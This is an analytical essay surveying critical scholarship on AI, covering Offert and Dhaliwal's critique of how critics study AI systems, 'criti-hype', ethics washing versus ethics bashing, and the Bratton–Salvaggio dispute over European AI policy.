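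The same applies to a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose it gives dangerous advice in answer to 2 per cent of medical questions. A critic who asks 50 such questions has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance would still be about 40 per cent. A screenshot of one dangerous answer would disprove a company's claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice, but it would not show how often this happens, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to use the chatbot. The study of image generators described earlier reduced this problem by requesting many images of each scene.

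The black box casuistry is the argument that, because nobody can know what happens inside an AI model, critics need only study its inputs and outputs. Offert and Dhaliwal agree that nobody can easily tell what a neural network does from its numbers alone. But engineers build new models from older ones whose history scholars can study, and a finished product usually combines several parts. Critics who ignore this tend to produce folk theories, which fit what users see but not how the system works. For example, if a chatbot refuses to discuss an election, a user may conclude that the company trained it to favour one party. But the refusal could also come from a separate filter or from instructions the company adds to every conversation, and each cause would need a different remedy.

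Critical scholars have a better excuse for not explaining how an AI system works when the system is secret than when it is complex. ProPublica, for example, never saw the full COMPAS formula, so it could show that error rates differed between groups but not how the formula produced each score.

The stack casuistry means inferring how a whole system, or algorithms in general, work from one failure. Offert and Dhaliwal's example is Safiya Umoja Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, the 2018 book about stereotypes in search results. They accept that the problems Noble found are real and structural, but question how she gets from a search result to that conclusion. This inference assumes that the same input always passes through the same layers, or "stack", and produces the same output. Websites now constantly show different versions to different users to see which works better, so a second researcher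 who repeats a search may be using a different system.

Critical scholarship can identify stereotypes in search results even when a system's output varies. A researcher could repeat each search from many accounts over several weeks and report how often a stereotype appears. This would establish a pattern, but explaining it would still require knowledge of the system.

Offert and Dhaliwal want stronger criticism, and say that AI's failures "go much deeper than a handful of examples might suggest". They suggest that critics now resemble a schoolmaster in a story by the German writer Jean Paul. The schoolmaster was too poor to buy books, so he wrote his own from the titles in a book fair catalogue. Offert and Dhaliwal want critics to learn more from technical fields and to apply close reading, the detailed analysis of a text, to complete AI systems. But they don't want scholars simply to copy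 computer scientists' tests, and they mock experiments that try to prove machines can make art by asking people to choose between two images on a screen.

In their short commentary, they do not count how often scholars make these mistakes. Even if scholars follow their advice, a company may replace the model before a careful study is finished. Scholars could publish their exact prompts, the model version and the number of attempts so that others can repeat the test on the new model.

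### When critics believe the sales pitch

Other critics err by believing companies' claims about their technology. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology studies, named this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on exaggerated claims about a technology and spreads them. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) applies the idea to software that supposedly detects emotions. A critic who warns that employers will learn everyone's secret feelings supports the makers' claim that the software can detect feelings. Regulators might then write rules against mind-reading and do nothing for an applicant rejected because a program wrongly labelled her anxious.

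Offert and Dhaliwal think that critics and companies both benefit from alarm about AI, because critics need something alarming to write about and the alarm makes a company's product look powerful. Scholars can also have financial reasons for choosing a fashionable topic. In *Economies of Virtue*, Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that their own book about the funding of AI ethics began with a grant of A$9,000, and that they realised the subject was "eminently fundable".

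Vinsel returned to the choice of research topics in a 2024 piece that NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He complained that scholars who publicly condemn technology's harms often study the newest product, which few people use yet, instead of the products that are hurting people now. Birhane and colleagues make much the same criticism of philosophers who write about superintelligence.

Critics probably amplify hype more than they create it. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied company websites, statements by prominent Silicon Valley figures and *New York Times* articles, and traced the excitement about chatbots to privileged insiders and a media frenzy.

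Vinsel's charge is also harder to apply now, because some claims that sounded like advertising in 2021 have come true. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 language models were reaching the top of some very difficult tests in fields such as software engineering. A critic who predicted this in 2021 and worried about programmers' jobs would not have been repeating hype.

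### Which criticisms survive better models?

Offert and Dhaliwal recall that image generators once drew extra fingers when asked for "a perfect human hand with five fingers", and that many critics used this glitch as evidence. Even an academic project on the authenticity of war photographs used it, although a real person in such a picture may have lost fingers. The latest models draw hands correctly, so arguments that relied on the glitch no longer have evidence to support them.

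A much more influential argument faces a similar difficulty. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". *Quo Vadis?* (2026) calls this the best-known version of the claim that such models lack genuine understanding. Bender and Alex Hanna went further in their 2025 book *The AI Con* and argued that what companies are developing as AI does not work for most of the world's people.

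A 2026 essay in The Philosophical Salon argues that the view that language models don't work is untenable. It cites a report that over 80 per cent of workers use AI tools their employers have not authorised. It also finds a contradiction in Bender and Hanna's book, which describes translators and illustrators who lost work to AI. Those losses would be hard to explain if AI's results were worthless.

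The contradiction is only partial. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, an article by other critics of AI in Liberal Currents, compares AI to cheap furniture, which became popular even though much of it does not survive a move. A machine translation can be worse than a professional's and still put her out of work if it costs a tenth as much. But Bender and Hanna can use this defence only if they accept that the tools work well enough for many buyers.

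Current models still fail in odd ways. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that they had not mastered a test of trick questions, and that leading models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes on what they had learned. Criticism that describes such faults helps people decide what to trust a model with this year, but it needs regular revision.

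Criticism of who controls a system lasts longer than criticism of its errors, and a better model can strengthen it. Suppose the police use face recognition on a march of 10,000 people. If the program misidentifies one person in 1,000, it will get about ten people wrong. If an improved version misidentifies one in 100,000, it will probably get nobody wrong, and the objection about false arrests becomes much weaker. But the objection to surveillance becomes stronger, because the police can now reliably name everyone who came.

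The Liberal Currents essay cites the US State Department's use of AI to find people whose speech conflicts with its foreign policy and cancel their visas. The AI will flag some people who have said nothing of the kind, but the essay argues that these mistakes hardly hinder a policy of suppressing speech, because they make everyone fear being next. Even without mistakes, the program would still punish people for what they said.

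Critics of control still have to follow the technology. An employer's threat to replace translators is more credible now than it was in 2021, and a union that relied on old examples of bad machine translation would be poorly prepared for it.

### Methods for people inside institutions

Criticism can be accurate and up to date but still leave builders unsure what to do. Lockwood (2026), whose position is close to the critics' own, makes this objection in *Equity Bias*. She credits data feminism with exposing the politics of technical decisions, but says its focus on data leaves out much of how people design and use whole systems. She finds design justice, Sasha Costanza-Chock's case for democratic participation in design, hard to fit into the bureaucracy and commercial limits of large projects. In her view, both lack concrete methods that work inside existing institutions without giving up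 their critical commitments.

A manager whose hiring software goes on sale in a month might follow data feminism and examine who has power. She would find that the employers who buy the software do. She can't change that, but she could add a way for applicants to correct errors, or refuse to sell to employers who won't hear appeals. Someone still has to work out which of these the company can do in a month and how much business it would lose.

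Lockwood proposes a three-stage framework: Equity Archaeology, Co-Creating Meaning and Ongoing Accountability. She treats bias as a sign of whose knowledge a system contains, and asks developers to bring in more perspectives instead of trying to remove bias altogether. For a program that supports people with post-traumatic stress, for example, she would include the experiences of former child soldiers, even where they clash with official accounts.

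Her objection is mostly fair, but critical scholars have produced some practical methods. The Seattle toolkit described earlier is one, although it is meant for activists, not officials. An institution may also reject a method because of what it requires. A county can easily adopt a checklist for improving its risk score, but is less likely to adopt one that ends with cancelling the contract. A company that sells only risk scores would not find abolition attractive even if the proposal had more practical detail.

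### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Critics have good reason to distrust companies that ask for ethical guidance. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as using ethical language to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which universities supply ethics research and technology companies gain a good reputation by paying for it. In 2019, for example, Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre. The company benefits from such funding even if the researchers remain free to criticise it.

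Disgust at this led some critics to dismiss ethics itself. The human rights expert Philip Alston joked in 2018 that he wanted to "strangle ethics", and Munn's charge that principles are useless has a similar tone. Bietti (2020) calls this reaction "ethics bashing" in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*. She thinks these critics confuse moral philosophy with corporate public relations, treat it as a rival to political action, or dismiss it as an academic luxury.

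In a longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action*, Bietti uses surveillance to show what they would lose. Someone who objects to surveillance mainly because its discriminatory effects harm people may accept it once those effects are small. Someone who worries that it discourages people from developing as individuals might allow uses that help them pursue worthwhile goals, if everyone can benefit. Someone who thinks covert monitoring denies people respect may want to ban nearly all of it. A legislator who knows only that surveillance feels creepy has no way to choose between these policies.

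Bietti also argues that critics can't avoid moral philosophy. Someone who calls a company's ethics board a fraud is making a moral judgement and should be ready to defend it. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) makes such a judgement too when it describes the history of professional philosophy as largely one of "sell-outs" who defend the rich and powerful. Calling them sell-outs, and not just people earning a living, requires a view about what philosophers owe to other people.

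She does not extend her defence of philosophy to most ethics work inside companies. She notes that Apple barred its resident philosopher from public appearances. According to an account she cites, the European Commission's expert group on AI spent months discussing "red lines" that AI should never cross, and then company participants insisted that the term could not appear in the document. She concludes that useful ethical work has to start mainly outside companies.

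Bietti is less convincing when she says that criticism centred on power makes dialogue between opposing sides harder. It probably does, but dialogue has little value if one side can remove the main topic. She recognises part of this problem when she says that not everyone has the same chance to be heard.

Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, warns that people who criticise AI can overlook their own responsibility for the values and behaviour it displays. For example, an employer who denounces a biased hiring program may have made the biased decisions it was trained on.

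### Do critics stop people from building?

Some people think critics hinder builders. Bratton's September 2025 essay *Is European AI A Lost Cause?* blames a "Critique Industry" of academics and public intellectuals for persuading Europe to regulate technology before building it. He had just sat on a panel in Venice about the "Eurostack", a plan for European chips, cloud services, software and AI. By his account, he was the only panellist arguing that Europe should build a stack around AI. He says the writer Evgeny Morozov wanted European AI only on very narrow terms. Of the other two panellists, one called for refusing AI, and the other described her success in helping to oppose data centres and, half in jest, summed up her position as "communism".

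Bratton also suspects that many critics have hardly used the AI systems they condemn. Some of his colleagues on an AI committee at the University of California, San Diego, where he teaches, wanted a ban. The mood changed after a 70-year-old history professor described spending four enjoyable hours discussing the Roman poet Lucretius with a chatbot. The story suggests that direct experience can change minds, but it does not address a colleague's complaint that companies had taken other people's art to train their models.

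Bratton's main historical evidence is Germany's turn against nuclear power, which protesters helped to bring about. He blames the closure of Germany's nuclear plants for about 5,500 deaths a year from coal, compared with about 1,000 in France, which kept its reactors. But Germany relied heavily on coal before it closed the plants, so the closures cannot explain all of those deaths.

Eryk Salvaggio, who works in media studies, replied in *Is the Media Studies Cabal in the Room With Us Right Now?* (Cybernetic Forests) that Bratton greatly overstates critics' influence. About 3.4 per cent of Europe's trained technology workers leave for the United States, which he attributes to higher pay and lower taxes, not to books by critics. He also says the number of Europeans in the industry has grown sevenfold since 2015, to about 3.5 million. On nuclear power, he replies that Europe still has 180 plants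 and that public debate made the industry more careful, which is a weak answer about Germany, the country Bratton was discussing.

Salvaggio concedes that regulation may lead some technology companies to move to the United States, but he would accept slower progress in return for safeguards. He also argues that people can see how the powerful might abuse AI without knowing what a neural network is. That is true of the visa programme, but someone who wants to repair a chatbot that refuses to discuss an election needs to know which part causes the refusal.

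Both accounts of critics' influence are somewhat uncomfortable for them. If Bratton is right, critics have changed European policy a great deal, perhaps for the worse. They have obstructed little if Salvaggio is right, but then they also can't have done much through policy for the groups they hope to help.

### Guidance for people who don't build AI

Critical work that doesn't help builders can still be useful to other people who make decisions about AI. In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), the AI Now Institute asks what kind of digital future Europe wants and recommends policies that would challenge the concentration of power in the technology industry and benefit the public. Some EuroStack advocates share some of the critics' concerns. *Noema* published Bratton's essay as a companion to *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* by Bria, the economist who started the EuroStack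 project and helped to organise the Venice panel.

Parviainen wants critical scholars to recommend measures that involve no new technology. When a system for distributing benefits proves biased, she says, the industry usually proposes a more accurate one and rarely considers changing taxes or building more cheap housing. That advice is more useful to a government minister than to a programmer, who can do little with it.

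Workers need a different kind of guidance. The Liberal Currents essay argues that employers can hold down wages by threatening to replace people with AI, even if the AI would do the work badly. In response, a union could demand a guarantee that the company will not cut pay when it introduces a new tool. The Philosophical Salon lists demands for the general public to make, including AI models that anyone can inspect and openness about how much energy they use.

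Critics reach the people who build and govern AI only if they write for them. Offert and Dhaliwal worry that their colleagues are "preaching to the choir", because scholars who read critical work on AI already believe that technology is political. A regulator who agrees may still have to turn the criticism into a rule that an inspector can enforce. If she accepts that hiring software gives employers too much power over applicants, she has to decide which programs to cover, how large a difference between groups to allow, and whether applicants can insist on a human decision. Critical scholars can tell her which harms to look for and whom to consult. She will probably also need a statistician to help set the allowed difference, and a lawyer or moral philosopher to work out what employers owe rejected applicants.
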